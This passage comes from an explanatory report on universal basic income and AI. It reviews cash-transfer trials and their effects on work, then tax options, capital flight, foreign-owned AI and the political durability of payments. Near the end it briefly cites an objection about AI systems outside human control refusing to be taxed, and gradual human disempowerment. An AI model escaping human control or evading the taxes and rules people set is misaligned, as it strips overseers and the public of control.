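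None of these observations exists yet for AI, and most could not, because too little time has passed. Someone who was 23 when ChatGPT appeared is now 27, and a clerk who lost her job to an AI agent at the start of 2026 has been out of work for less than a year. The next American survey of displaced workers should take place in January 2028 and cover 2025–27, the first three-year period in which agents were in wide use. It will record how many people from each occupation are back in work, but it will leave out graduates who never had a job.

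## Do people work less when income is unconditional?

Since 1968, researchers have been giving people money without requiring them to work and recording how much they work. In the best recent trial in a rich country, recipients worked a little over an hour less per week. Whether that matters depends on what the payment replaces, who receives it and whether anyone else wants the work.

### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

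Suppose a cook earns $20 an hour for 40 hours a week, or $800, and starts to receive an unconditional $200 a week. She could cut her hours to 35 and still have $900, which is more money and more free time than before. An hour off still costs her $20 in lost pay, but she can now better afford it. Economists call the resulting reduction in work the income effect. It may be small, and someone who would rather have the money will keep working 40 hours.

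The other effect comes from benefits that shrink as people earn. An unemployed man who receives $800 a month in benefits is offered a job that pays $1,500 a month after tax. If his benefit stops when he takes the job, he gains only $700, in effect losing 53% of his pay. If an unconditional payment of $800 replaces the benefit, he keeps it and gains the full $1,500. He is no richer than before while unemployed, but he has a much better reason to take the job.

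So an unconditional payment can reduce work or increase it, depending largely on what people received before. The cook had no benefits to lose, so only the income effect applies to her. Some supporters also expect cash to increase work by helping people pay for the childcare or transport they need to work, an argument Corinth and Mayhew (2026) mention in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a review for the American Enterprise Institute.

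A real UBI would also need taxes. With the 30% tax from the earlier example, an hour off would cost the cook only $14, which is another reason to work less. Outside money or existing budgets paid for the trials below, so none of them measured how such a tax would affect work.

### The main trials

Changes in the table are relative to the comparison group. "Not significant" means that chance could easily explain the difference.

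| Trial | Who received what | Comparison group | Employment | Hours | Earnings | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US negative income tax, 1968–82 | Low-income families, a guaranteed income that shrank as they earned, mostly for 3–5 years (about 8,700 participants, including the comparison groups) | Existing benefits only | Fell | Down by two to four full-time weeks a year | Fell, by a disputed amount | No common measure |
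| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people, €560 a month for 2 years | About 173,000 unemployed people on ordinary benefits | No clear change in the first year | Not recorded | No clear change | Higher, in a survey that few people answered |
| OpenResearch, US, 2020–23 | 1,000 people on low incomes, $1,000 a month for 3 years | 2,000 people on $50 a month | −4.1 points | −1.3 a week | −$1,800 a year, including other income | Higher in the first year only |
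| Germany, 2021–24 | 107 people living alone, €1,200 a month for 3 years | 1,580 people with small survey fees | −0.3 points, not significant | −1.3 a week, not significant | −€54 a month after tax, not significant | Better mental health |
| Kenya, from 2018 (results after about 2 years) | Every adult in 44 villages, $0.75 a day for 12 years | 100 villages without payments | Less wage work, more self-employment | No net change | Business income after costs up by about half | Less depression, more satisfaction |

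The old American experiments tested a negative income tax. Researchers guaranteed families an income, at levels from half the poverty line to well above it, and cut the payment by between 30 and 80 cents for each dollar earned. The payment discouraged work among families that had not been on welfare, both because it made them richer and because it shrank when they earned more. The economist Philip Robins compared the four experiments in 1985 and found that husbands worked about two fewer full-time weeks a year, wives and women heading families alone about three, and young people about four.

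These figures probably overstate how much a UBI would reduce work. Families had a reason to under-report their earnings, because higher earnings cut the payment. The trials were also temporary, which gave people a reason to put off working. If a family loses 50 cents of payment per dollar earned, an hour off from a $4 job costs $2 during the trial and $4 afterwards. The basic findings are now in doubt too, because *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a re-analysis with newly digitised records overturns the accepted account of how the payments affected work hours, divorce and happiness.

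Finland came closest to testing the effect of benefit withdrawal alone on how much people work. Kela, the national benefits agency, replaced the basic unemployment benefit of randomly chosen people with an unconditional payment of about the same size, which they kept if they found work. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022) calculated that this reduced the share of pay a person lost on taking a full-time job by 23 percentage points. In the first year, recipients worked hardly any more days than the comparison group. They worked about six more days in the second year, but a benefit reform that affected the two groups differently makes that result hard to interpret.

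Employment changed little in the Finnish experiment, although recipients had better incentives to work and no duty to look for a job. That should disappoint both those who expected the incentives to get many people into work and those who expected people to work less without the duty. Lawrence Mead argued that many people on welfare need a requirement before they get a job, but these Finns did about as well without one. Perhaps many of them could not find an employer willing to hire them.

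### A payment on top of everything else

The strongest trial of the income effect by itself is one that the non-profit OpenResearch ran in Texas and Illinois. Sam Altman helped finance it, according to Rogelberg, though the results are less favourable to a UBI than a supporter might have hoped. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) studied people aged 21 to 40 whose household incomes averaged about $29,900. The payment raised those incomes by about 40%. An exceptional 96% of participants responded to the final survey, and the researchers could check many of the answers against employers' reports to state agencies.

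Recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be employed than the comparison group. Their partners, who received no payments, cut their hours by about as much. Household income from other sources was about $3,200 a year lower, or 28 cents for every extra dollar of payment. A household that received $11,400 a year more than a comparison household therefore ended up about $8,200 better off.

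People spent most of the extra time on leisure. The trial can rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare or looking for a job. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but there was no clear increase in the number who did. They also didn't report fewer obstacles to working, which counts against the argument that cash helps people work by paying for childcare and transport. Recipients in their twenties may have studied more, though that could be chance.

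In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, an article for BIEN, Mureithi (2026) says the findings challenge "simplistic claims" that unconditional payments inevitably make people unwilling to work. That's fair, since most recipients who would have worked without the money also worked with it. But the reduction in work was not trivial, and it grew over the three years, though recipients may have begun to catch up as the payments neared their end.

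The German trial seems to contradict the American one. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found almost no difference in employment between recipients and the comparison group. Miriam Witz of the German project said in UBIE's interview *Debunking the social hammock myth* that the American study had found slight reductions in working hours "while we found none".

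The two trials' results are closer than this suggests. The German trial estimated that recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, the same as the American estimate. But it had only 107 recipients, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 3.3 hours to a rise of 0.6. The range for employment, from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of nearly 5, includes the American result. The German results therefore rule out a mass withdrawal from work, but they cannot show that Germans responded less than Americans.

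German and American recipients may still have cut back on work in different ways. About 5% fewer German recipients worked full time and 3% more worked part time, although neither change is quite statistically significant. In the United States, most of the reduction came from people not working at all. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that low-paid American jobs offer little choice of hours. At the start of their trial, 44% of employed participants wanted to work either more or fewer hours.

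The wellbeing results differ more. In the American trial, life satisfaction and mental health improved in the first year, then returned to the comparison group's level. *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*, by Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, reports better mental health among the German recipients, who also saved about a third of the money. Savings might make the benefit last longer, but the German recipients also lived alone, so they did not have to share the payment.

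### When a whole community receives the money

In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly paid every adult in the chosen villages, so the money could also affect local wages and shops. *Universal Basic Income* (2023), by Abhijit Banerjee, Tavneet Suri and co-authors, reports that people in villages promised 12 years of payments worked fewer hours for wages and slightly more in their own businesses. The fall in wage work was entirely in farming, and the number of non-farm businesses rose by 25%. Two of the five authors are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, but the villages were assigned at random and 97% of households responded.

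Alaska's annual dividend, which was $1,606 in 2019, is the nearest equivalent to an unconditional income in a rich country, because nearly every resident receives it. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states. They found that the dividend had no effect on the share of people in work and increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. They think that some people worked less, but that others found work because Alaskans spent the money in local shops and restaurants.

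Studies of Alaska's dividend disagree about whether it reduces work. Corinth and Mayhew cite a study by Feinberg and Kuehn that found a 10% rise in income from the dividend reduced work by up to 1.5% among men and 1.8% among married women. The dividend is also far too small to live on, so its effects cannot show what people would do if they could afford not to work.

Lottery winners do sometimes have that choice. David Cesarini and co-authors (2017) found that Swedish winners' annual earnings fell by roughly 1% of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 would earn about $1,000 a year less. The drop was immediate and lasting. Mikhail Golosov and co-authors (2024) estimated that American winners' earnings fell by 52 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income, nearly twice the household figure in the OpenResearch trial.

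The "per dollar" figure, however, depends on how long the money lasts. If the Swedish winner spreads $100,000 over 40 years, she has $2,500 a year to spend, leaving interest aside, and gives up 40 cents of earnings for each of those dollars. If she spends it over ten years, she has $10,000 a year and gives up 10 cents per dollar. Researchers usually have to assume how long the money lasts because they cannot see what lottery winners spend.

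Participants in the study by Vivalt and colleagues used nearly all of their payments as they arrived, on purchases or on working less, even though they knew the money would stop after three years. People who planned over their whole lives would have saved about 90% of it and spent only about $95 a month more than the comparison group. So a permanent payment might not reduce hours much more, dollar for dollar, than this temporary one did. Giving up a job is a bigger step, though, and people may hesitate to take it when they know they will soon need another one.

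### Why the results differ

Unconditional cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries increased the amount people worked, on average. This finding comes from a review of 115 studies of 72 programmes, whose summary Knight (2026) quotes in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*. Poor countries differ from rich ones mainly because many people there could do useful work if they had some capital. A Kenyan farmer who wants to open a shop needs money for stock, and banks may not lend it to her. The finding is therefore little evidence of how unconditional income would affect an American accountant who has lost her job to AI and could already borrow to start a firm.

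Duration mattered in Kenya as well. In other villages, GiveDirectly made the same monthly payments for only two years, or gave each adult about $500 at once. By the time of the survey, people in all the paid villages had received similar amounts. But the two-year payments had led to fewer new businesses than the lump sums, and probably fewer than the 12-year payments. People who know more money is coming can afford to save towards a larger investment.

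Within rich countries, the results depend a good deal on who receives the money. Finland's trial enrolled unemployed people, many of whom had no hours to cut. Germany's enrolled people who lived alone, so it could not include partners who worked less. In the OpenResearch trial, participants with higher incomes at the start reduced their earnings more, and Golosov and co-authors found the same among lottery winners. Most cash trials select people on low incomes, so they may understate how much a UBI would reduce work among the better off. However, the taxes needed to fund a UBI would leave many of those people poorer, which would push them to work more.

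The comparison group's income also affects what a trial tests. In Finland, the comparison group got about as much money while unemployed as the recipients did, so the trial tested the effects of conditions and benefit withdrawal. The comparison group in the American OpenResearch trial got $50 a month, so that trial tested a large addition to income. People who cite Finland to say that basic income doesn't reduce work and people who cite OpenResearch to say that it does may both be right.

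The estimated effect on employment also depends on the data source. In surveys, OpenResearch recipients were 2.3 percentage points less likely to be employed than the comparison group. In employers' records, which covered fewer of the participants and missed much freelance work, the gap was 6.6 points. The headline figure of 4.1 points combines the two sources, but many smaller trials had only surveys.

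### What more than 100 American pilots add

The Daily Economy's sceptical article *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show* relies on Corinth and Mayhew's review and reports its numbers accurately. The review covers 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid out $481 million to about 41,000 people. Only 52 pilots had published results. Of those, 35 were randomised trials, and 30 of the 35 reported employment. On average, employment rose by 0.8 percentage points across these 30 trials but fell by 3.2 points in the four with at least 500 recipients.

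The Daily Economy calls these four the "bigger and more credible" studies and concludes that work falls when people receive unearned income. They are certainly bigger:

| Pilot | Recipients | Change in employment, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | −4 |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | +0.2 |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 | −4.1 |
| Compton, California | 695 | −5 |

But even a large trial can be unreliable if many participants drop out. The Los Angeles pilot lost 55% of its original sample, so nobody knows whether the people who answered the last survey resembled those who did not. Suppose a trial has 100 recipients and 100 comparison people, and half of each group work. All the recipients respond, but 40 of the comparison group drop out, 30 because they are busy at work and 10 who have no job. Only 20 of the remaining 60, or 33%, have jobs, compared with 50% of recipients. The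 payment appears to have raised employment by 17 points, although it had no effect. If the 30 had been unemployed people who lost touch, the payment would appear to have lowered employment.

Leaving out Los Angeles hardly changes the average, which becomes a fall of 3.0 points. This objection therefore doesn't overturn the sceptics' conclusion, but the conclusion then depends on three trials, one of which found no effect. Weighting all 30 results by the number of recipients instead gives an average fall of about 0.4 points. This estimate is no better, because the Los Angeles pilot accounts for 30% of the weight, but it shows how much the answer depends on the choice of trials.

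The small pilots are too imprecise to show whether unconditional cash changes how much people work. A typical pilot had about 150 recipients. With a comparison group of 175 and about half of the people employed, chance alone can easily produce an 11-percentage-point difference in employment in either direction, even if nobody drops out of the study. The published effects range from a fall of 19 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20 in Denver. Cash is unlikely to have such different effects in two American places.

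Baby's First Years gave 400 low-income mothers $333 a month and 600 others $20 a month for more than six years, and kept in touch with most of them. Employment was about one percentage point lower among mothers who received the larger payment, a difference that was not statistically significant. That payment was only a third as large as OpenResearch's, and Vivalt and colleagues calculate that the response per dollar was similar. The well-designed American trials therefore suggest a small or moderate fall in work that probably grows with the size of the payment.

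Supporters also read the evidence selectively. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment, and reports that full-time work among participants rose substantially in nearly 60% of programmes. The group advocates such payments and funded some of the early pilots. Its memo combines randomised trials with weaker study designs and participants' own accounts.

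A rise in employment among participants proves little about the effect of the cash, because many of these pilots took place while the economy was recovering from the pandemic. In OpenResearch's surveys, the share of the comparison group with jobs rose from 59% before the trial to an average of 74% during it, while the share of recipients with jobs rose from 58% to about 72%. Without a comparison group, the 14-point rise among recipients would have looked like a result of the cash, which in fact slightly reduced employment.

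### Did recipients hold out for better jobs?

A UBI is supposed to let people refuse bad jobs, and so make employers offer better ones. If that happened in the trials, recipients should have asked for more before taking a job, or ended up in jobs with higher pay or better conditions.

In the German study, recipients said they would need about €2,424 a month after tax to accept a new job, and the comparison group said €2,497. The recipients' figure was lower, the opposite of what harder bargaining would produce, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups said they would quit after a pay cut of about 11%. Recipients did send fewer job applications, about one every six months, compared with one and a half in the comparison group. This could mean that they felt less pressure to leave their jobs, but it does not look like hard bargaining.

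American recipients' average spell without work was 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's 7.8 months. They were more likely to have applied for a job recently but applied to fewer jobs in total, which suggests they were either choosier or trying less hard. The extra time did not lead to better jobs. Their average hourly wage was 13 cents lower, and the trial rules out a gain of more than 58 cents. Vivalt and colleagues also asked about benefits, training, schedules and treatment by managers, and found no overall improvement.

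These results count against the claim that a UBI gives workers bargaining power, but the trials were not a very good test of it. A warehouse in Dallas sets its pay for everyone who might apply, and hardly any of them were in the trial. Recipients also knew the money would stop. Someone who leaves a bad job in the second year soon needs another, so in terms of the shirking model she still has much to fear from dismissal.

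Evidence from Kenya offers some support for the claim that a UBI strengthens workers. When every adult in a village received the money, wages in farming and construction rose, and people wanted higher pay to take a job on a public works project. Part of the increase may have come from higher local spending, because shops and builders needed more workers. But fewer villagers also wanted wage work, so employers had to pay more or look elsewhere. If a UBI does strengthen workers in rich countries, it will probably be because more people can afford to turn down work, not because each recipient negotiates better.

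### If jobs become scarce

Corinth and Mayhew doubt that we can predict from the pilots how people would behave in an economy that AI had already transformed. The payments were temporary, so few people will have planned their lives around them. Most recipients also had neighbours who still went to work, and a universal payment might weaken the expectation that everyone should work. Some evidence for this comes from the 1970s, when every family in the Canadian town of Dauphin could claim a negative income tax. The sociologists David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner (2017) estimated that participation in work fell by about 11 percentage points, and attributed nearly a third of the fall to the offer being open to the whole town.

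A given fall in labour supply would also reduce output less if jobs were scarce. In the example of 100 job seekers and 90 jobs from the discussion of blame, suppose that everyone receives a UBI and four workers quit. If employers can replace them from among the ten people without work, 90 people still have jobs. The economy produces about as much as before, and those who most wanted a job are more likely to have one. In a town with no unemployed people, four resignations would leave four jobs empty.

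An ordinary trial would produce the same result in both towns. It compares recipients with other people, so its result would reflect the four who quit but not the four who took their places. Its estimate of lost tax would be equally misleading, because if somebody else does the work, that person pays the tax. Bernhard and colleagues estimate that lower taxes and social contributions added 7% to 8% to the cost of the German payments, and Vivalt and colleagues put the figure for their trial at about 4%.

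The only direct evidence again comes from Kenya. Villagers worked fewer hours for wages, but the amount of wage work done in the villages did not change, apparently because people from outside took over those hours. One would expect this where many people nearby want work.

Replacing people who leave would be harder where jobs need training, since a redundant bookkeeper cannot take over from a nurse the following week. The hours people cut are also harder to pass on than whole jobs. If thirty people each work 1.3 hours a week less, they give up about 39 hours, roughly one full-time job, but an employer could turn those hours into a vacancy only if most of the thirty were on its payroll. And in the OpenResearch trial, people without a degree reduced their work more than graduates did, so the openings might be mainly in warehouses and restaurants, while AI reduces the hiring of junior programmers.

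## Who would pay, and would the provision last?

Unlike the basic income trials, a national scheme would need new revenue every year. How hard that is to raise depends mostly on how much of a country's income still comes from wages, and on whether the country can tax the owners who receive the rest.

### Gross and net cost

The gross cost of a UBI is the sum of all the payments, while the net cost is only the amount that moves from one person to another. Suppose five people have incomes of $0, $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000, and each receives $12,000 and pays 30% of their income in tax, as in the earlier break-even example. The gross cost is $60,000, or 30% of their combined income. But the person in the middle breaks even, and the two richest people pay a net $18,000 to the two poorest, so the net cost is 9% of combined income.

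Opponents tend to quote the gross cost and supporters the net cost. The net cost better measures how much the scheme takes from those who pay for it. The gross cost matters because it sets the tax rate, which is 30% for all five people even though 9% of income changes hands. Ending other benefits would reduce the new tax needed, at the expense of the people who relied on them.

### When wages shrink as a share of income

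If every person receives a fifth of GDP per person, the gross cost is 20% of GDP. In the United States, each person would receive roughly $18,000 a year. If a tax on wages alone funded this, the rate would have to be 33% if labour's share of GDP is 60%, and 67% if it is 30%. This tax would be on top of existing taxes, which are about 25% of American GDP.

Even 67% is too low an estimate, because people work less when they keep less of their pay. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on wages can raise as a share of output:

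maximum revenue = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly hours respond to take-home pay. Suppose ε is 0.5, so that hours fall by about 0.5% when the share of pay that workers keep falls by 1%. The maximum is then 46% of output at a labour share of 60%, 26% at 30%, and less than 10% at 10%. The American government would need 45% of GDP to fund its present spending and the UBI. In this model it could only just raise that from wages today, and could not if the labour share halved.

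To fund a UBI, a tax on all income would need a rate of 20% whatever the labour share. A falling labour share therefore does not make a UBI unaffordable, but somebody other than workers has to pay for it. If output doubles while the labour share halves, total wages are unchanged, so a tax on wages alone could still fund a UBI with its original purchasing power at a rate of 33%. That rate would reach 67% only if the payment grew along with the economy.

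### Where the income would go

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey proposed taxes for an automated economy. They expect income to shift to physical capital, such as computers and robots. In their model, production needs both equipment and instructions for using it, which come from people or AI. Once AI can supply all the instructions, another copy of the software costs very little, but another robot or data centre still takes materials and time to build. Physical capital is then the scarce input, so its share of income approaches 100%, leaving almost none for human work or AI software.

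The table adds some practical weaknesses to their assessment.

| What the state taxes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Income from capital, including computing power and robots | Reaches the income that should grow most | Owners can move capital abroad or misreport its income |
| Permits to build computers and robots | The state collects before the equipment exists, so evasion is harder | Needs close monitoring of what firms build |
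| AI use | Reaches highly concentrated income at first | Raises little if software becomes cheap |
| Land | Cannot leave the country, and its supply is fixed | All natural resources together earn less than 5% of income |
| Consumption | Does not penalise saving | Takes a larger share of income from the poor, who spend more of what they have |
| Wealth | Reaches concentrated holdings directly | Owners can hide assets or emigrate |

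Growiec and colleagues conclude that the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are a UBI paid for by taxes on capital, and universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the capital itself. Both could produce the same incomes after tax. Under the tax, however, a small group still owns the machines and has reason to hide the income and to lobby for smaller payments. A UBI also has to be raised to keep up with capital income, whereas shares in the capital grow automatically. If a UBI rises only with prices while capital income grows by 8% a year in real terms, the UBI's share of capital income falls to about a fifth of its original level in 20 years.

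The weak point in this reasoning is the prediction that AI software will earn almost nothing. The prediction would hold if many firms sold equally good systems. But a firm with a lasting lead could charge far more than it costs to make another copy, and a tax on computers and robots would then miss much of the income. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave market power out of their framework and do not estimate how much a capital tax would reduce investment.

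### Slower investment

Korinek and Lockwood put consumption taxes first, because taxing capital income discourages investment. Suppose a woman has $100 that she can spend now or invest until it doubles. With a 25% tax on purchases, she can buy $80 worth of goods now or $160 worth later, so waiting still doubles what she gets. With a 50% tax on investment income instead, she can buy $100 worth now or $150 worth later. Some people in her position will then spend the money instead of investing it, so the economy will have fewer machines.

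Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of 37.5% could replace all current American taxes. Also funding the UBI of 20% of GDP would raise the rate to 67.5% on the same assumptions, so something priced at $100 would cost $167.50. At that rate, many people would avoid the tax by paying builders in cash or doing the work themselves. Where such avoidance limits consumption taxes, Korinek and Lockwood accept a tax on capital income as a second-best way to redistribute.

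They also favour taxing rents, which are returns above what was needed to attract the investment, such as monopoly profits. Taxing them does not reduce investment, because the owner would have invested for less. But rents are hard to recognise. If an investor puts $1 million into each of ten AI companies, nine fail and the tenth returns $11 million, she has made 10% overall. A tax office that looked only at the tenth company would see a return of 1,000%.

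In a more distant scenario, AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything. A consumption tax then misses most of the economy, and the state has to tax capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, since whatever the state takes this year can no longer grow. In their simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. At 4%, if AI-owned capital grows from 100 to 120, people receive 4.8 and 115.2 remains to grow.

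Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though according to the editor's note on his paper with Lockwood, the company had no input. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a response to an earlier draft, the economist Weinzierl (2025) thinks they worry too much about taxing capital. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits. He argues that such taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, which may be worth more than the investment they discourage. He also doubts that a large UBI would help societies cope well with displacement, and suggests subsidising meaningful work instead. Finally, he asks why AI systems outside human control would let anyone tax them, an objection that is hard to answer and applies to every tax in the table.

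### Avoidance and capital flight

Korinek and Lockwood's model has no borders, so nobody in it can escape a tax by moving money abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) includes such responses. On its assumptions, a 2% wealth tax would lead people to declare about 1.5% less wealth and move 4% of it offshore, which would leave roughly 95% of the expected revenue.

Estimates of what a wealth tax would raise may be optimistic. Marius Brülhart and co-authors (2022) found that when a Swiss canton cut its wealth tax by one percentage point, declared wealth rose by at least 43% within six years. The response might be smaller in other countries, because moving to another canton is easier than emigrating and Swiss banks did not report their customers' wealth to the tax office. But the result suggests that the revenue from a wealth tax depends heavily on how well the authorities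 can see what people own.

Growiec and colleagues think that a UBI financed by capital would probably need international coordination, because owners could otherwise move their capital to countries that do not tax it. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, but in January 2026 they exempted American groups from two of its main charges. Growiec and colleagues also discuss a proposal to base companies' contributions on their sales in a country, since a company cannot move its customers to a tax haven.

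### Countries that use AI owned abroad

A country can lose the income from AI, even if it keeps all its customers and factories, when its firms buy the software from a foreign company. For example, a British law firm might replace £1 million of labour costs with a £400,000 licence for foreign AI software. Taxes take about a third of labour costs in a typical rich country, so the state used to collect about £333,000. If the firm keeps the £600,000 it saves as profit, corporation tax at 25% brings in £150,000. The firm can deduct the licence fee as an expense, and the AI company pays its taxes elsewhere. If the AI company were British and most of the fee were profit, the state could collect up to £100,000 more.

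Wossnig concludes from his simulations that corporate taxes, robot taxes and taxes on AI use largely miss the fees that local customers pay to a foreign company. A levy on what the company earns from those customers would work, as would a withholding tax, which the customer deducts from the payment. A wealth tax on residents would not help, because the company's owners live abroad. Without an effective tax, the foreign owners reinvest their income in the country and end up owning about 70% of its capital. Wossnig presents these results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as forecasts.

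This kind of levy would not finance a UBI by itself. In the main version of the model, the income from AI software stays at about an eighth of output. A 10% levy on that income would raise about 1.25% of GDP, a sixteenth of the cost of a UBI set at 20% of GDP. Even if the income rose to a quarter of output, as Wossnig thinks possible, the levy would raise only 2.5% of GDP.

The country where the owners live can also retaliate. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after the United States broke off trade talks over it. Britain's tax treaty with the United States generally rules out withholding taxes on royalties, so Britain would have to renegotiate the treaty to impose one. This is a serious problem for plans to support displaced workers everywhere by taxing AI, because most countries will be customers of AI companies rather than home to them.

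Wossnig reports several objections to the seemingly simpler option of a tax per token, the small unit of text in which AI companies measure use. AI companies decide how their systems divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the number of tokens, and therefore the tax, without changing the service. Prices also fall very quickly. A tax of $1 per million tokens equals 10% of a $10 price but 2,000% of a five-cent price. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids both problems. Korinek and Lockwood would collect it through ordinary sales taxes and exempt business use to avoid discouraging production.

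### Cash or services as automation spreads

Automation also changes the cost of existing commitments. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union, where taxes take about 37% of labour income and 20% of capital income. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5% of all tasks in private industry and another 2.5% in public services such as health care and education. Output grows by about 12%, but if public services grow with demand, the budget deficit rises by nearly 1% of output.

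Most of the increase comes from lost tax revenue. The state loses about €17 when €100 of income shifts from wages to capital. The rest of the increase comes from the rising cost of public services. Hospitals, for example, have to match pay elsewhere to keep their nurses, even if machines take over little of the nurses' work. Wages rise by 2.8% in the scenario, which makes public services about 1.5% more expensive relative to other goods.

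| Change in the deficit, as % of output | Services grow with demand | Services stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Residents own all capital | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Foreigners own the added capital, and only residents pay capital tax | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners own the added capital and pay tax where it is used | +0.8 | +0.2 |

Growth therefore easily covers the cost of existing services if residents own the machines and nobody expects the services to improve. Governments could expand them by 7.3% without increasing the deficit, but demand grows by 11.3%. Automating public services faster lowers their cost, but it also moves more income from wages to capital, and in most EU countries the lost tax exceeds the saving. AI that makes teachers and doctors more productive without replacing them reduces the deficit.

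Cash looks cheaper in this model. EU governments pay cash benefits worth 17.6% of output. If these rise only with prices, their cost falls by about 2% of output, more than enough to offset the larger deficit. But this saving arises because recipients' incomes fall behind everyone else's, so a UBI fixed at 20% of GDP would save nothing.

The choice between cash and services also determines who bears the risk of rising wages. If higher wages make care more expensive, a state that provides care has to cover the increase, while a state that pays a fixed sum leaves the recipient able to buy less care. This favours services over cash for people who need a lot of help. The risk matters less for broadband or bus travel, where labour is a smaller part of the cost or machines can replace it more easily.

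The result reverses if wages fall. In a version of the model where firms cannot obtain more capital, wages drop by 9% to 10% and public services become cheaper. Labour-intensive services would then be easiest to afford when workers were worst off, an argument for UBS and public jobs that supporters seldom make. Bastani and colleagues assume full employment throughout. If automation left many people without work, the state would collect less tax and pay more benefits, so the deficit would be larger than they estimate.

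### Bargaining power without work

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *Defining the Intelligence Curse* (2025) argues that even a state that could afford to support people might lose its reasons for doing so. Most governments depend on taxes from people's work, so they gain from schools, roads and courts that make people more productive. Workers can also strike or leave. If AI does the work, governments will depend on taxes from AI companies instead, and money spent on ordinary people will bring in nothing. Drago and Laine accept that parents may still want human teachers, but they think governments would no longer have an economic incentive to fund schools.

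Drago and Laine base their argument on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer populations and worse governments than one would expect. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, but nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil, because it does not run out and can replace soldiers and officials too. They add that a state spending its AI revenue on a UBI could fall behind rivals that reinvested theirs. If reinvestment raised a rival's growth from 8% to 10% a year, its economy would be 44% larger after 20 years than it would have been without reinvestment.

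*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and co-authors, extends the argument beyond government budgets. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to take part. This can end without anyone planning a takeover, because each firm or ministry replaces people when its competitors do. Losses in one area also make it harder to resist in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying against the taxes that support displaced workers.

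Oil states also provide evidence against a simple version of this argument. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threats that rulers face. Oman's sultan was fighting an armed rebellion when he began to expand public services. People may still be able to threaten a ruler who does not need their labour, although an automated army would make that harder.

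Norway did not need a rebellion to share its oil wealth. It was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and its public fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but strong democracies did not. They consider Norway's path difficult to copy, but it is the more relevant example for countries that already have working elections and courts.

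Spending on pensioners supports the same reply, since politicians hesitate to cut the benefits of people who vote. A sceptic can answer that younger workers accept the cost because they expect to grow old themselves, and that the state still depends on their work. No country has yet shown what voters can obtain when the economy needs hardly any of them to work.

### Votes and constitutions in Alaska

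Alaska is close to a test case because it has free elections and its government was long funded mainly by oil. Since 1976 its constitution has protected the principal of its oil fund, so politicians may spend only the earnings, but it does not protect the yearly dividend. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the earnings for public spending, and 83% said no.

That protected the dividend until oil prices collapsed. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of its funding, cutting the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled a year later that the dividend depends on the legislature's annual budget, regardless of the formula in the law. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised full dividends, but legislators kept paying less than the formula required. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, when that sum bought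 more than three times as much.

The dividend has therefore survived for over 40 years but has not kept its value. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so the dividend competes with schools and police for the same limited revenue. Voters still cared about the payment, but many also wanted public services without new taxes. A UBI with its own tax would be easier to defend than one funded from the same fixed budget as everything else. Protecting a fund in the constitution also does not secure the payment if politicians can still decide who gets the fund's income.

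### Payments that lose their value

A government can cut the real value of a payment without a vote by keeping the amount fixed while prices rise. When Iran raised the prices of fuel and bread in December 2010, it began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the time. The payments came to more than a quarter of a typical household's income. The amount stayed the same for over a decade, while sanctions and a falling currency helped push prices up roughly tenfold. In 2022 the government introduced larger payments for most households as it ended another subsidy, and inflation began to reduce their value too.

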